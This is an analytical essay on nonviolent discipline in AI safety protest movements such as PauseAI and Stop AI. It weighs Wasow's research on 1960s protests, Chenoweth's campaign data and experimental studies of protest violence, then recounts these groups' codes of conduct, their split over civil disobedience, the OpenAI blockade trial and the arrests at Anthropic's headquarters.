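# Nonviolent discipline in AI safety protest movements

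## Nonviolent discipline and the evidence from 1960s protests

Nonviolent discipline means keeping everyone who acts for a movement from using violence, even when provoked. Groups that protest the development of advanced AI have made it a rule. Their members fear that companies will build systems more capable than people and lose control of them, and some also fear mass unemployment. *March to Stop Superintelligence*, a call to march in Washington from the campaign If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, gives the starkest version of the first fear, that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds such a system with today's methods.

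The movement is small. About 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI and other technology companies in February 2026, and *One year of PauseAI UK* describes the march as the largest protest ever held solely about the risks of AI. PauseAI, a network founded in 2023, uses lawful protest and lobbying to campaign for a halt to the development of frontier AI (the most capable systems). PauseAI US is a separate organisation. Two former PauseAI participants started Stop AI in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2024 after a dispute over law-breaking, according to Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). Stop AI wants governments to ban smarter-than-human AI permanently. Its members practise civil disobedience, which means they openly break laws in nonviolent protest and accept the risk of arrest.

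Violence, disruption and law-breaking overlap, but organisers need to distinguish them. A march with a permit can stop traffic without breaking any law. In February 2025, Wynd Kaufmyn of Stop AI blocked the gates of OpenAI's headquarters, and prosecutors charged her with misdemeanours including trespassing (Gazetteer SF, *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*, 2026). The blockade was disruptive and may have been illegal, but it was not violent. Nonviolent discipline rules out protester-initiated violence, meaning injury or property damage begun by protesters rather than by police or opponents.

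PauseAI and Stop AI both defend nonviolence partly by arguing that it works. PauseAI's *Protesters Code of Conduct* calls violence "the quickest way to undermine our message". Stop AI appeals to the record of past nonviolent movements on its website, as quoted in UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026). Researchers can check these causal claims against history.

### How protest reaches people who never see it

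In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), Omar Wasow, a political scientist then at Princeton, examined black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. Much of the other research compares whole campaigns across countries. Erica Chenoweth, for example, found that nonviolent campaigns succeeded about twice as often as violent ones. Wasow's study is closer to the choice an organiser faces, because he compared places and months within a single country, during a struggle in which some protesters used violence and others refused to.

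In December 1962, about 5% of Americans named civil rights as the country's most important problem. By the middle of 1963, 48% did. Concern then shifted, and in August 1967 about 41% named crime, riots or similar disorder, which Wasow groups under the label "social control". Wasow argues that protesters caused a good part of these swings, though many political scientists would look to presidents and candidates for the cause.

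Agenda seeding is his term for how activists put an issue into the news and influence how it is described. Hardly anyone watches a protest in person, so it can affect distant voters only through press coverage. Civil rights organisers understood this and often scheduled Southern protests for the morning so that film could reach New York in time for the evening news. They chose Selma, Alabama, partly because nearby Montgomery had television stations.

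Wasow sorts protests into four cases, according to whether the protesters use violence and whether the police (or vigilantes) do.

| Protesters | Police or vigilantes | Coverage Wasow predicts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent | Restrained | Less of it, about rights | March on Washington, 1963 |
| Nonviolent | Violent | More of it, about rights | Selma, 1965 |
| Violent | Restrained | About riots and disorder | Albany, Georgia, 1962 |
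| Violent | Violent | Much of it, about riots and disorder | Watts, Los Angeles, 1965 |

In this scheme, the police affect how much the press writes, and the protesters decide whether it writes about rights or riots. The bottom row, where both sides fight, bears most on discipline, because Wasow expects the "tie" to go to the side of order. Civil rights leaders picked Birmingham and Selma because they expected the local police chiefs to lose their tempers in front of cameras. The plan works only if the marchers do not hit back. In Albany, some protesters threw bricks and bottles at officers whom the police chief, Laurie Pritchett, had deliberately kept restrained, and the *New York Times* put the scene on its front page. Martin Luther King and other leaders called off further protests and declared a day of penance.

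To test whether newspaper coverage matched his predictions, Wasow drew 500 protests at random, 385 of them nonviolent and 115 with some violence by protesters, and collected 3,213 articles about them. The word "march" was about two and a half times as common in coverage of the nonviolent events, and "shot" was about three times as common in coverage of the violent ones. Even a neutral word like "store" appeared in different contexts. In stories about nonviolent protests, the store was the target of a boycott or sit-in in about 46% of cases, while 77% of the articles about violent protests that used the word also used "riot".

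Some of this was inevitable, because reporters covering a looted shop have to mention the looting, whatever their sympathies. Events in which only one side used violence are a more informative test. Reporters still wrote about rights rather than riots when police attacked peaceful protesters, and they still wrote about riots when protesters attacked police who had not used force.

### Votes in counties near a protest

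Press coverage matters to an organiser mainly if it persuades people, which Wasow measured using the Democratic share of each county's presidential vote in 1964, 1968 and 1972. The Democrats had become the party of civil rights by then, so he used their share as a proxy for support of the protesters' cause. He counted a county as exposed if a protest took place within 100 miles of it during the two years before the election and involved at least ten participants in one of his data sets, or ten arrests in the other. Local news covers roughly that distance, so a Philadelphia paper might well report on unrest in Newark, 85 miles away.

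In words, the model is:

Democratic share = β₁ × (protest nearby) + β₂ × (Democratic share at the previous election) + controls + a fixed term for each county + error

The controls include income, education, unemployment and the size of the black population. The fixed term accounts for permanent differences between counties, so in effect Wasow compares each county with itself in other years. The coefficient of interest, β₁, is the change in Democratic share associated with exposure. Wasow also repeated the analysis on pairs of exposed and unexposed counties with similar populations.

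Wasow wanted to study white voters, but county totals do not show how each racial group voted, so his main estimates cover counties where at least 90% of residents were white. The Democratic vote share in these counties rose by about 1.6 percentage points near nonviolent protests and fell by 2.2 to 5.4 points, depending on the model, near violent ones.

In a county that casts 50,000 votes, one percentage point is 500 votes. Nonviolent protest nearby adds about 800 votes to the Democrat's total, while violent protest nearby reduces it by 1,100 to 2,700. If all of the voters lost after violent protest switch to the Republican, the gap between the two candidates changes by twice as much, or 2,200 to 5,400 votes. The change is smaller if some of them stay home or vote for a third candidate.

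*Do protests work?*, a critical review of research on protest outcomes, rates the evidence for a gain from nonviolence as low in quality and the evidence on violence as medium. The problem is that organisers may have held peaceful protests in counties that were already shifting toward the Democrats. County fixed effects remove permanent differences between counties but not shifts over time, and matching only balances measured traits. The panel results on violence are open to the same objection, but Wasow also tested the effect of violence in another way.

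### Rain in April 1968

King's murder on April 4, 1968 set off a wave of unrest, and Wasow's data include 137 violent protests that month. Simple comparisons of counties near those protests with counties farther away put the Democratic loss that November at 1.6 to 1.8 points. But cities with riots may have differed from cities without them in ways that also influenced the vote.

Ideally, researchers would assign riots to cities at random. Wasow used rainfall as a rough substitute, because people are less likely to gather in the street when it is wet. Economists call this kind of variable an instrument, meaning that it changes the suspected cause, here rioting, and affects the outcome only through that cause. Wasow first used rainfall around each county to predict whether it would be near a violent protest. He then related this predicted exposure, instead of the actual exposure, to the November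 vote. If the instrument is sound, the second step captures only the variation in rioting caused by the weather.

Using rain in the week after the murder, when about 95% of the violence occurred, he estimated a loss of 5.6 points. The estimate rose to 7.9 points when he weighted the counties to make exposed and unexposed ones more similar. In the county of 50,000 voters, that is a loss of 2,800 to 3,950 votes. He then ran two placebo tests, in which the method should find no effect. Protest predicted from rain earlier in April, before King died, had no detectable relation to the November vote. Neither did protest predicted from rain between April 11 and 30, when only about 5% of the violent protests took place.

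These estimates are three to five times as large as the simple comparisons, and they are imprecise. *Do protests work?* lists a standard error of 2.48 points for the smaller one, which implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7 to 10.4 points. By that measure the sign is fairly secure, because the interval excludes zero, but the interval is too wide to establish the size of the effect.

Wasow used a more cautious figure to test whether the riots decided the election. He simulated the 1968 contest 10,000 times, assuming that King had lived and the April violence had not occurred. In each run he shifted around 1.96 points of the vote in the exposed counties from the Republican, Richard Nixon, to the Democrat, Hubert Humphrey. Humphrey won 7,519 of the 10,000 elections. In the most common result he gained Delaware, Illinois, Missouri, New Jersey and Ohio and finished with 275 electoral votes,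 five more than he needed.

The simulation's result depends on two assumptions, so it does not establish a 75% chance that riots made Nixon president. The first is that the effect was real and about 1.96 points, since the runs differ only by small random variation around that number. The second is that all the votes Humphrey lost went to Nixon. The segregationist George Wallace was also on the ballot, and a voter who left Humphrey for Wallace added nothing to Nixon's total.

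### Is rain a fair lottery?

An instrument is invalid if it affects the outcome by any path other than the treatment being studied. *Rain, Rain, Go Away* (Mellon 2025) raises this problem for every study that uses weather as an instrument. Mellon reviewed 289 studies and found 194 variables that researchers had already linked to weather. Each is a possible alternative path, and he calculated that many of the links were strong enough to overturn published results.

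It is hard to see how a wet week in April could affect a vote in November except through what happened on the streets that week. But rain could have kept mourners from peaceful vigils as well as rioters at home. If so, the estimate mixes the effect of the riots with that of the vigils. Wasow could not separate the two because his source for nonviolent events lists only 18 black-led ones in the four weeks after the murder.

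Another problem is that rainfall and shifts in voting both tend to be similar across a region, so neighbouring counties are not independent observations. Simulations in *Spurious Weather Effects* (2015) show that when both patterns are present, standard tests can find a nonexistent effect in up to 99% of cases. The natural check is to repeat the test using rainfall on placebo dates, when no effect is expected, and more dates make the check stronger. *Do protests work?* praises a study of the 2009 Tea Party protests that used 627 placebo dates, whereas Wasow used two placebo periods.

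In a later study, *Weather to protest*, Klein Teeselink and Melios used rainfall to argue that the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020 raised the Democratic vote. *Do protests work?* excludes this study from its pooled estimate because six of the study's nine placebo periods also gave statistically significant results, including one about a month before the protests began. Neither of Wasow's two placebo periods gave a significant result.

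More awkwardly, Wasow's footnotes show that rain before King's murder predicted where riots broke out afterward almost as well as rain during the riot week did. If rain mattered because it kept people indoors, rain in the riot week should predict the riots and rain before the murder should not. The F-statistic is the usual measure of how strongly an instrument predicts, and researchers treat values under 10 as weak. In the unweighted models, it is 38.7 for rain in the riot week, 36.6 for the days before the murder, and 37.9 for the rest of April.

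The most likely explanation is that rainfall that month varied partly by region, and that some regions had more riots than others for reasons unrelated to weather. This does not invalidate the result, because only rain during the week of the riots was associated with a change in the vote, and regional differences alone are unlikely to produce that pattern. But it does make the rainfall look less like random assignment. A grade of medium seems about right for this evidence.

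*Do protests work?* reviews the studies' methods but does not replicate their results, although Wasow's data are public. The reviewer discloses a 2024 donation to PauseAI US and would advise against violence whatever the studies found.

### The missing step in public opinion

Wasow argues that protests affect press coverage, which shifts public opinion and then votes. He tested these links with Granger causality tests, which check whether adding past values of one series improves a forecast of another based only on its own past. Nonviolent protest predicted front-page headlines and congressional speeches about civil rights the next day, and public concern about civil rights the next month. Violent protest predicted headlines and speeches about riots, but not public concern about social control.

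The backlash story depends on that link. Wasow suggests that the null result may mean there is no such effect, or that the data are too coarse to detect it, since the polls came at irregular intervals and he had to interpolate between them. Pollsters did not ask the question between January and July 1968, a period that includes the April riots. On a graph, riots and concern about disorder do rise and fall together from 1964 to 1968, so the second explanation is plausible, though it is still a guess about missing data.

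He also had no county-by-county record of what people read or watched in the 1960s, so he could not check whether votes shifted more in counties that saw more riot coverage. People living within 100 miles of a riot had reasons to be frightened apart from the coverage. An organiser can therefore put more trust in the finding that votes shifted than in the explanation of why.

### From 1968 to protests about AI

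A writer in Current Affairs (2020) accepted Wasow's empirical findings but objected that his research "frames the issues badly". Wasow asks only which tactics enlarged a political coalition, and he allows that answering violence with violence may be moral even where it is not strategic.

Omar Wasow cautions that his findings may depend on the amount of violence. More than 750 black-led protests turned violent in the years he studied, and he writes that fewer might have had a substantively different effect, or none. His main measure cannot test this because it records only whether a county was near any violent protest, not how many. He mentions research suggesting that small amounts of political violence can bring concessions while large amounts bring repression. Some later evidence also points that way. Ryan Enos and two colleagues found that the 1992 Los Angeles riot moved some local votes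 in a liberal direction.

Enos has urged caution about drawing lessons from the 1960s. He told Stanford Social Innovation Review that the riots came at a time of nearly peak racial tension and were far more destructive than any recent protests. Applying those lessons to AI calls for even more caution. Wasow built his model for a subordinate minority facing a dominant majority, and the voters who turned away from the Democrats in 1968 were responding to black protesters through fears about race and crime that long predated the riots. People who protest outside AI companies do not form such a minority, and no party stands for their cause as the Democrats stood for civil rights, so even Democratic vote share, as a measure of a protest's effect, has no obvious counterpart. The part of Wasow's model about the press carries over best, because reporters still have to decide whether to cover a confrontation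 as a story about the demand or about the disorder.

The kind of violence differs as well. Wasow's main catalogue of violent protests includes only events with at least 30 participants and detectable injury or property damage. His estimates are about riots, with fires, looted shops and hundreds of arrests, that recurred across the country for years. A movement that can bring 300 people to a march is unlikely to cause anything similar. A more realistic risk is violence by one person acting alone or nearly so, as in the 2026 attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, which Fortune covered. Wasow's data would not have included such an attack. Newspapers might cover it as they covered riots, focusing on the danger rather than the movement's demand, or they might cover it as a crime story about one man. His results don't provide an estimate of how many supporters a movement would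 lose in either case.

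## Evidence from mass campaigns and experiments

The best-known evidence that nonviolence outperforms violence comes from Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, political scientists who compared mass campaigns around the world. In 2006, Chenoweth, who had studied terrorism, civil war and revolution, suspected that only violent force had achieved major political change, according to Harvard Gazette's *Nonviolent resistance proves potent weapon* (2019). A workshop then gave Chenoweth the idea of proving it.

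Chenoweth and Stephan classed 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 as violent or nonviolent by their main method, and recorded whether each succeeded fully, partly or not at all (Onken, Shemia-Goeke and Martin, 2021, *Learning from criticisms of civil resistance*). All were maximalist campaigns, meaning mass campaigns to remove a national leader or win territorial independence.

A later version of Chenoweth and Stephan's data includes only campaigns with at least 1,000 participants in at least one year and organisations that connect their events over time. These rules, which Holmberg (2023) sets out in *The decline in success of nonviolent conflicts*, exclude a single march, however large. Violent campaigns must also involve at least 25 deaths in a year. The threshold was higher in the original data because Chenoweth and Stephan took their violent cases mainly from a catalogue of wars with at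 least 1,000 battle deaths, as Kadivar and Ketchley (2018) point out in *Sticks, Stones, and Molotov Cocktails*.

A campaign counts as nonviolent if its participants mostly used methods such as protests, strikes and boycotts, even if some also threw stones. This is a looser standard than nonviolent discipline. A campaign counts as successful if its whole goal was achieved within a year of its peak and the campaign was the reason.

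By 2020 the list had grown. Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, counted 628 maximalist campaigns from 1900 to 2019, of which 325 were mainly nonviolent and 303 involved organised armed resistance. These are the rounded results for the 565 that had ended:

| Outcome | Nonviolent campaigns | Violent campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 51% | 26% |
| Limited success | 16% | 12% |
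| Failure | 33% | 61% |

The entry rules could distort this comparison in either direction. A peaceful movement that police crush in its first week may never reach 1,000 participants, so its failure isn't counted. Neither is the failure of an armed group that collapses before it has fought many battles.

### Participation and defections

Chenoweth's explanation for the gap starts with participation. More people can join a boycott or a strike than a guerrilla army, because they don't need weapons or a willingness to kill, so nonviolent campaigns tend to be larger and to draw on more parts of society. Governments depend on many of the same parts of society to keep running, and a broad campaign has more chances to persuade some of the people in them to stop cooperating.

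In Serbia in 2000, security forces defected by refusing orders to shoot at demonstrators. White business owners in South Africa also came out in support of the anti-apartheid movement after strikes, boycotts and sanctions. In an early study, which Holmberg cites, Stephan and Chenoweth estimated that defections by security forces made success 46 times as likely. Some of that effect probably reflects soldiers abandoning governments that were already falling.

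In this account, discipline matters because it affects how people react to repression. If police attack peaceful marchers, outrage may bring more marchers and make officers reluctant to obey orders. If the marchers attack first, the government can say it is protecting the public. Wasow makes a similar argument about who gets the blame in the press, but here the audience also includes the people who carry out the government's orders.

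### The decline since 2010

The success rate of nonviolent campaigns reached 65% in the 1990s but has been below 34% since 2010, according to Chenoweth. The rate for violent campaigns fell to 8%. Because violent campaigns' success fell proportionally more, the advantage of nonviolence grew from two-to-one to four-to-one, although the gap in percentage points hardly changed.

Chenoweth attributes the recent decline in the success of nonviolent campaigns more to changes in the movements themselves than to outside conditions. In the 1990s, the average nonviolent campaign involved 2.7% of the population at its peak, compared with only 1.3% after 2010. Organisers have also come to rely on street demonstrations, which are easier to arrange than a general strike but put less pressure on a government. Social media helps them gather a crowd quickly, often before they have an organisation that can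 plan or negotiate. Governments may also have become harder to remove, as some have survived repeated challenges and others have learned to infiltrate movements and provoke them into violence. The United States has also retreated from promoting democracy abroad.

Chenoweth's last explanation, the growth of radical flanks, bears directly on discipline. A radical flank is a part of a movement, or a separate group, that uses more extreme tactics than the rest. Between 30% and 35% of nonviolent movements had a violent flank from the 1970s until 2010, and more than half did in the following decade. Chenoweth writes that street fighting or attacks on counterprotesters tend to reduce a movement's chances of success, because they bring indiscriminate repression and make it harder to present the victims as innocent.

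The evidence for that last claim is weaker than the article suggests. Chenoweth cites Wasow's work and Chenoweth and Schock's earlier study, *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?* (2015), which concluded that large nonviolent campaigns often succeed despite violent flanks but seldom because of them. But as Kadivar and Ketchley note, the cross-national part of that study found that violent flanks had no significant effect on success in either direction. Violent flanks did become more common as success rates fell, but participation also fell and online organising grew over the same period.

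Holmberg tested several of the proposed causes by comparing campaigns from 1945 to 1999 with those from 2000 to 2013. The later campaigns mobilised fewer people and made less use of their opponents' dependence on them. That fits Chenoweth's emphasis on participation, although the data end too early to cover most of the decade in question.

### The 3.5% rule

Activists often take a turnout target from the "3.5% rule", the claim from this research that no government has withstood a challenge in which 3.5% of its population mobilised against it during a peak event. In Britain that would be about 2.4 million people.

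At least two governments have survived campaigns involving more than 3.5% of the population. Direct Action Everywhere, an animal rights group that had used the 3.5% rule in its own strategy, reports that Chenoweth identified failed campaigns in Brunei in 1962, with 4% of the population, and in Bahrain from 2011 to 2014, with 6%. Campaigns also seem able to win with less than 3.5%. In the 1990s, when most nonviolent campaigns succeeded, average peak participation was below that level.

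Chenoweth calls the 3.5% figure a descriptive statistic about past movements and a possible rule of thumb, and warns that reaching it without broader public support does not guarantee success. Politics Outdoors' *The 3.5% fallacy* (2025) adds that a fixed percentage distracts from other influences, such as international pressure and private defections by leaders. A movement that brought 3.5% of a country into the streets would usually already have years of organising and wide sympathy behind it, and those may matter more than the number.

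### How much violence is in a nonviolent campaign?

Alexei Anisin, a critic of this research, re-sorted the campaigns into four groups instead of two: fully nonviolent campaigns, those with unarmed violence such as rioting or throwing stones, those in which people used violence to defend themselves against the state, and fully violent campaigns. Nonviolent campaigns then looked less successful than Chenoweth and Stephan had reported, and campaigns with unarmed or defensive violence looked more successful. He also added campaigns from the 1800s, when violent ones won more often than not.

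Onken and colleagues, who are broadly sympathetic to nonviolence, answer that Anisin's categories are just as open to dispute. He classed Madagascar's 1991–93 campaign as unarmed violence, but newswire reports mention rock-throwing at only 2% of its 147 events. Onken and colleagues also doubt that the 1800s are a useful guide, since rebels then could get weapons much closer to a government's.

Their more important objection is about the size of movements. Large movements are more likely to win, but also more likely to include some people who throw things and to have reporters present when it happens. Violence could therefore accompany victory without contributing to it. They quote the sociologist William Gamson, who called violence "more a symptom of success than a cause".

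Onken and colleagues cite research by Dahl and others suggesting that movements choose methods based on their prospects. A group that expects wide support can plan strikes and marches, while a group with few supporters may take up arms because it has no other way to apply pressure. If so, part of the gap between the success rates of nonviolent campaigns (51%) and violent ones (26%) reflects the popularity of their causes, which weakens the case for nonviolence. Chenoweth reports that the gap remains after accounting for the type of regime, its military capacity and its use of repression, but these factors don't show how popular a movement could have become.

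### Riots and concessions

Kadivar and Ketchley measured unarmed violence directly, using news reports of protests between 1990 and 2004 in 103 countries that were not full democracies. They tested whether protest in one month predicted political liberalisation in the next. A country counted as liberalising if it rose at least three points on a democracy scale from −10 to 10. A one-standard-deviation increase in riots was associated with an 8% higher rate of liberalisation, compared with 13% for property damage and defacement, and 15% for picketing, which is peaceful.

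Violence did not appear to prevent reform, but peaceful protest seemed at least as effective. The two rose and fell together, which makes it hard to separate their effects. When Kadivar and Ketchley included both in one model, the estimate for violence stayed positive but was no longer statistically significant.

They also found unarmed violence by the opposition in 30 of 82 transitions to democracy between 1980 and 2010. These included Chile, Poland and Serbia, which scholars often present as models of nonviolence. In Egypt's 2011 revolution, crowds burned down at least a quarter of the country's police stations. Police withdrew from the streets, and peaceful protesters were able to occupy the squares. Many celebrated campaigns therefore won without complete discipline. But the count of transitions includes only countries where democracy arrived, so it cannot show whether violence made success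 more likely.

The more recent *Violence, what is it good for?* (Onursal, Hobbs and Wells, 2024) covers democracies as well. It found that across 119 countries from 1990 to 2019, governments made more concessions in years with more riotous protests, though the relationship depended on how democratic the country was. Onursal, Hobbs and Wells argue that repeated riots wear down a government's resources and will. But a year with many riots may also be a year of unusually widespread anger, which could produce concessions by itself.

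Ryan Enos and his colleagues had a better way to isolate the effect of a riot. The 1992 Los Angeles riot took place about a month before an election that was already on the calendar, and voters in that election decided on funding for public schools and for universities. They had voted on similar measures in 1990. The researchers expected the riot to influence views on schools, which voters associated with poor black neighbourhoods, much more than views on universities. They calculated:

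Net change = (school support in 1992 − school support in 1990) − (university support in 1992 − university support in 1990)

Support for schools rose by a net 4.9 percentage points across 1,676 precincts near the riot. The estimated gain was 7.3 points among black voters and 2.8 among white voters, and there was almost no change in other large Californian counties. New voters seem to explain much of the gain. About 24,600 people registered in the week after the riot, compared with about 5,600 in the week before. The riot had interrupted registration and officials extended the deadline, so some of these people would have registered anyway, but the surge was larger than in comparable elections.

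Both this result and Wasow's can be true. Enos and his colleagues studied people who lived near a single riot, many of whom shared the rioters' grievances, while Wasow's main estimates concern overwhelmingly white counties during years of repeated riots. Violence may rally people who already identify with the rioters and repel voters who watch from farther away. The Los Angeles riot also killed 54 people, and a gain in votes for school funding does not make up for those deaths.

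### Experiments on public support

Experimenters can avoid some of these problems because they decide who learns about violence. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg recruited 800 people online and gave each one of four newspaper articles, according to Stanford News' *Violence by protesters can lead the public to support them less* (2018). The articles described a white nationalist rally and an anti-racist counterprotest. The researchers based the articles on real events in Charlottesville and Berkeley but changed details so that neither side was violent, only one was, or both were.

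When only the anti-racists were violent, readers saw them as less reasonable, identified with them less and supported them less. Support for the white nationalists rose. Violence by the white nationalists did not increase overall support for the anti-racists. It also did not reduce support for the white nationalists, apparently because readers already thought so badly of them.

A group with public sympathy therefore has more to lose from violence than a group that most people already despise. Polls show considerable public worry about AI, which suggests that AI protesters have sympathy to lose. Opponents also gained support in the experiment. If that result carries over, an attack on an AI executive could make people more sympathetic to the company. But the participants read one partly invented article and gave their opinions immediately afterwards, so the experiment does not show how long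 a loss of support lasts, or whether it persists through months of other news about the same movement.

*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* reports three more experiments, on protests for animal rights, for Black Lives Matter and against Donald Trump. Extreme tactics again reduced support, because people identified less with the movement. The paper's definition of "extreme" includes inflammatory rhetoric and blocking traffic as well as damaging property, so the combined result does not isolate the effect of violence.

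Extreme tactics get attention. Feinberg told the Washington Examiner in *The Activist's Dilemma* that protesters who want media coverage have a reason to go further, but risk losing support for their cause if they do. A small movement that struggles to make the news will find extreme tactics tempting.

Committed members may also misjudge the damage. After a violent outbreak linked to Spain's 15M protest movement, support for the movement fell less among its core supporters than among weak supporters, opponents and people who had not taken a side. An organiser who asks only fellow activists how an action went will hear from the people it was least likely to put off.

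Protest can also influence policy without winning public approval. Researchers presented protest scenarios to American citizens, members of civic organisations and public officials, and found that violent protest produced disapproval but also greater responsiveness on policy. This may be because officials who dislike a group can still want to restore calm.

### What carries over to AI protest

Chenoweth's data measure whether campaigns brought down governments or won independence, not whether they gained public support or got a democracy to pass a regulation. Chenoweth notes that thousands of other campaigns since 1900 have sought goals such as corporate accountability and policy change, but leaves them out because comparable figures are not widely available. An AI group that cites the two-to-one advantage as its own odds of success is therefore applying a figure from a different kind of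 campaign. Climate activists have made a similar leap, and *Social movements and the (mis)use of research* sympathetically critiques Extinction Rebellion's reliance on the 3.5% rule.

The London march of about 300 people was also too small to meet the data's minimum of 1,000 participants by itself. Reaching 3.5% of Britain's population would take about 8,000 times as many people as marched.

The evidence for gains from violence applies even less well to AI safety protests. *How urban riots influence political behavior*, a study of voting after the 2011 London riots, argues that riots can help minorities by informing other voters about their challenges. That argument applies only when the public has overlooked a community's hardship. AI protesters are mostly trying to convince people of a danger that would affect everyone, and a riot provides no evidence of that danger. They also don't have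 neighbourhoods of people who share their grievance and might register to vote in large numbers after a riot.

European campaigns against genetically modified crops are a closer match, since activists wanted governments to restrict a profitable technology. In the late 1990s, small, theatrical protests drew wide coverage. Supermarkets removed genetically modified ingredients from their products, and the European Union stopped approving new modified crops for several years. The activists had advantages that AI protesters may lack, including sympathetic parties in several governments and a public already anxious about food after mad cow disease. Their success suggests that a movement may not need millions of marchers to win regulation, but it does not show how much nonviolence contributed.

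Defection seems to be the most useful part of Chenoweth's theory for AI protesters. AI companies need researchers, investors and suppliers, as governments need soldiers and officials. An employee with doubts can resign, speak publicly or help legislators understand the technology. Employees have less reason to do any of this for a movement that frightens them or threatens their colleagues, so even a small amount of violence could hurt the movement. This is an inference from campaigns against governments, and the data include no cases that would test it on a company.

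## Choosing between lawful protest and civil disobedience

An organiser who rejects violence still has to write a rule that members can follow. "No violence" does not settle questions such as whether members may break the law, insult a company's employees or go on hunger strike outside its offices. PauseAI and Stop AI both forbid violence, but they disagree about whether members may break the law.

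### What PauseAI's code forbids

Everyone who joins a PauseAI protest promises to follow the group's code of conduct. Its nonviolence clause prohibits "physical or verbal aggression", so a protester who screams abuse at an engineer breaks the rule.

PauseAI's protesters also promise not to provoke aggression in others. A strict reading might rule out part of the civil rights strategy in Birmingham and Selma. PauseAI was probably thinking of taunting, but the clause doesn't distinguish between goading a police officer and marching peacefully where officers are likely to lose their tempers.

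Another clause makes protesters responsible for obeying local, regional and national laws. They must cooperate with police and follow their instructions, unless doing so conflicts with the protesters' rights or safety. A protester could use that exception to stay on a public pavement where she has a right to stand, but it would not help someone who had chained a company's door.

Protesters must also report threatening behaviour to organisers or the police immediately, and report any other breach of the code to organisers or "other appropriate authorities". This makes each participant partly responsible for everyone else's discipline. The code sets no penalty for a breach.

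In its code, PauseAI justifies nonviolence as a way to protect its message, but it gives no separate reason for obeying the law. Its statement of values suggests one. PauseAI wants members to be "extra careful to not look crazy" because people often dismiss its concerns as crazy, and it also wants to welcome newcomers and stay out of party politics. An arrest could make all of this harder, even if the protester was nonviolent.

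### The split over breaking the law

Guido Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner, who founded Stop AI, met through PauseAI. Reichstadter already had a record of illegal protest. In June 2022 he spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest the Supreme Court's abortion ruling. The two men wanted to use similar methods against AI companies.

Holly Elmore, the founder and executive director of PauseAI US, told Fortune "I kicked them out" and said the disagreement was over civil disobedience. UnHerd, which interviewed Reichstadter, also traces Stop AI to the founders' interest in tactics that PauseAI does not allow, but does not mention an expulsion. Both describe a dispute about breaking the law, with no suggestion that either man was arguing for violence at the time.

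### Stop AI's blockades in court

Stop AI members blocked the doors of OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters several times between October 2024 and February 2025. The last blockade led to the first trial of a Stop AI member in the city. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* gives the prosecution's account.

On February 22, 2025, protesters chained and padlocked the front door and sat down in front of it. OpenAI called the police. Officers told the protesters that they were on private property and could continue on the public sidewalk a few feet away. The protesters refused to move, so the officers cited them and cut the chain.

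Wynd Kaufmyn, one of the protesters, had taught engineering at City College of San Francisco for 40 years. Before her trial, she said her lawyer would use a necessity defence, which excuses a crime committed to prevent a more serious harm. The defence also subpoenaed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to question him about the dangers of AI, but the court quashed the subpoena in December 2025, according to Gazetteer SF.

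In June 2026 the jury convicted Kaufmyn of interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026) reports that she was sentenced to 14 days minus time served, which left about a week. This is why some news reports give her sentence as one week and others as two. She went to jail on August 14, and IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) reports that she is believed to be the first person jailed for an anti-AI protest.

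Police had also booked Reichstadter into jail in December 2025 for allegedly violating a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI. In February 2026 he was still awaiting trial over the blockades.

Stop AI calls its blockades nonviolent on two grounds, conduct and self-defence. The protesters sat in a doorway and waited for the police. KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial* reports that the group also claims a "right of necessity" to take nonviolent action against an imminent threat to people's lives.

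The first part is convincing. The District Attorney's account mentions no injury and no damage to the building, and the chain that police cut belonged to the protesters. But a chain could trap people inside during a fire, whereas a row of protesters could stand up and let them out. An organiser who allows blockades should probably require that anyone inside can always get out.

The second part is an argument for breaking the law, and it doesn't help show that a blockade is nonviolent. It is also risky for a group that wants to keep discipline, because someone who believes that a company is about to kill everyone could use self-defence to justify far more than sitting in a doorway. Stop AI therefore needs a separate reason not to go further. It gives a practical one, that nonviolent movements win, and sometimes a moral one, as when a member at a vigil in late 2025 called the lives of AI company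 workers "sacred".

### Hunger strikes, marches and the November arrests

In September 2025, Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters. He wanted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to meet him and called for an end to AI development. He took only vitamins and electrolytes, and stopped after 30 days without a response because, he said, his body was beginning to shut down. Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, held a separate hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London.

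Reichstadter seems to have acted independently of Stop AI. UnHerd reports that he left the group in August 2025 amid internal disputes, and Stop AI says it removed him that year. But Gazetteer SF described him as affiliated with the group when Kaufmyn's trial began in 2026, so the separation may not have lasted.

He was back outside Anthropic on November 19, 2026, the day its shares began trading. KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) reports that more than 100 people rallied there. Many wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. Focal News' *Four Arrested as Anti-AI Protesters Block Anthropic Headquarters on IPO Day* (2026) reports that dozens of protesters sat or stood in the doorway around noon, and private security guards could not persuade them to leave.

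Police arrested four people at about 2:30 p.m., including Reichstadter. An officer told Pho (2026, *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*) that all four would be ticketed, given a court date and released. Stop AI members kept picketing after the arrests, but not everyone in the crowd belonged to the group. David Krueger, a professor who founded the AI safety nonprofit Evitable, spoke at the rally. So did Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in September. Police also arrested protesters outside the Nasdaq exchange in New York that day.

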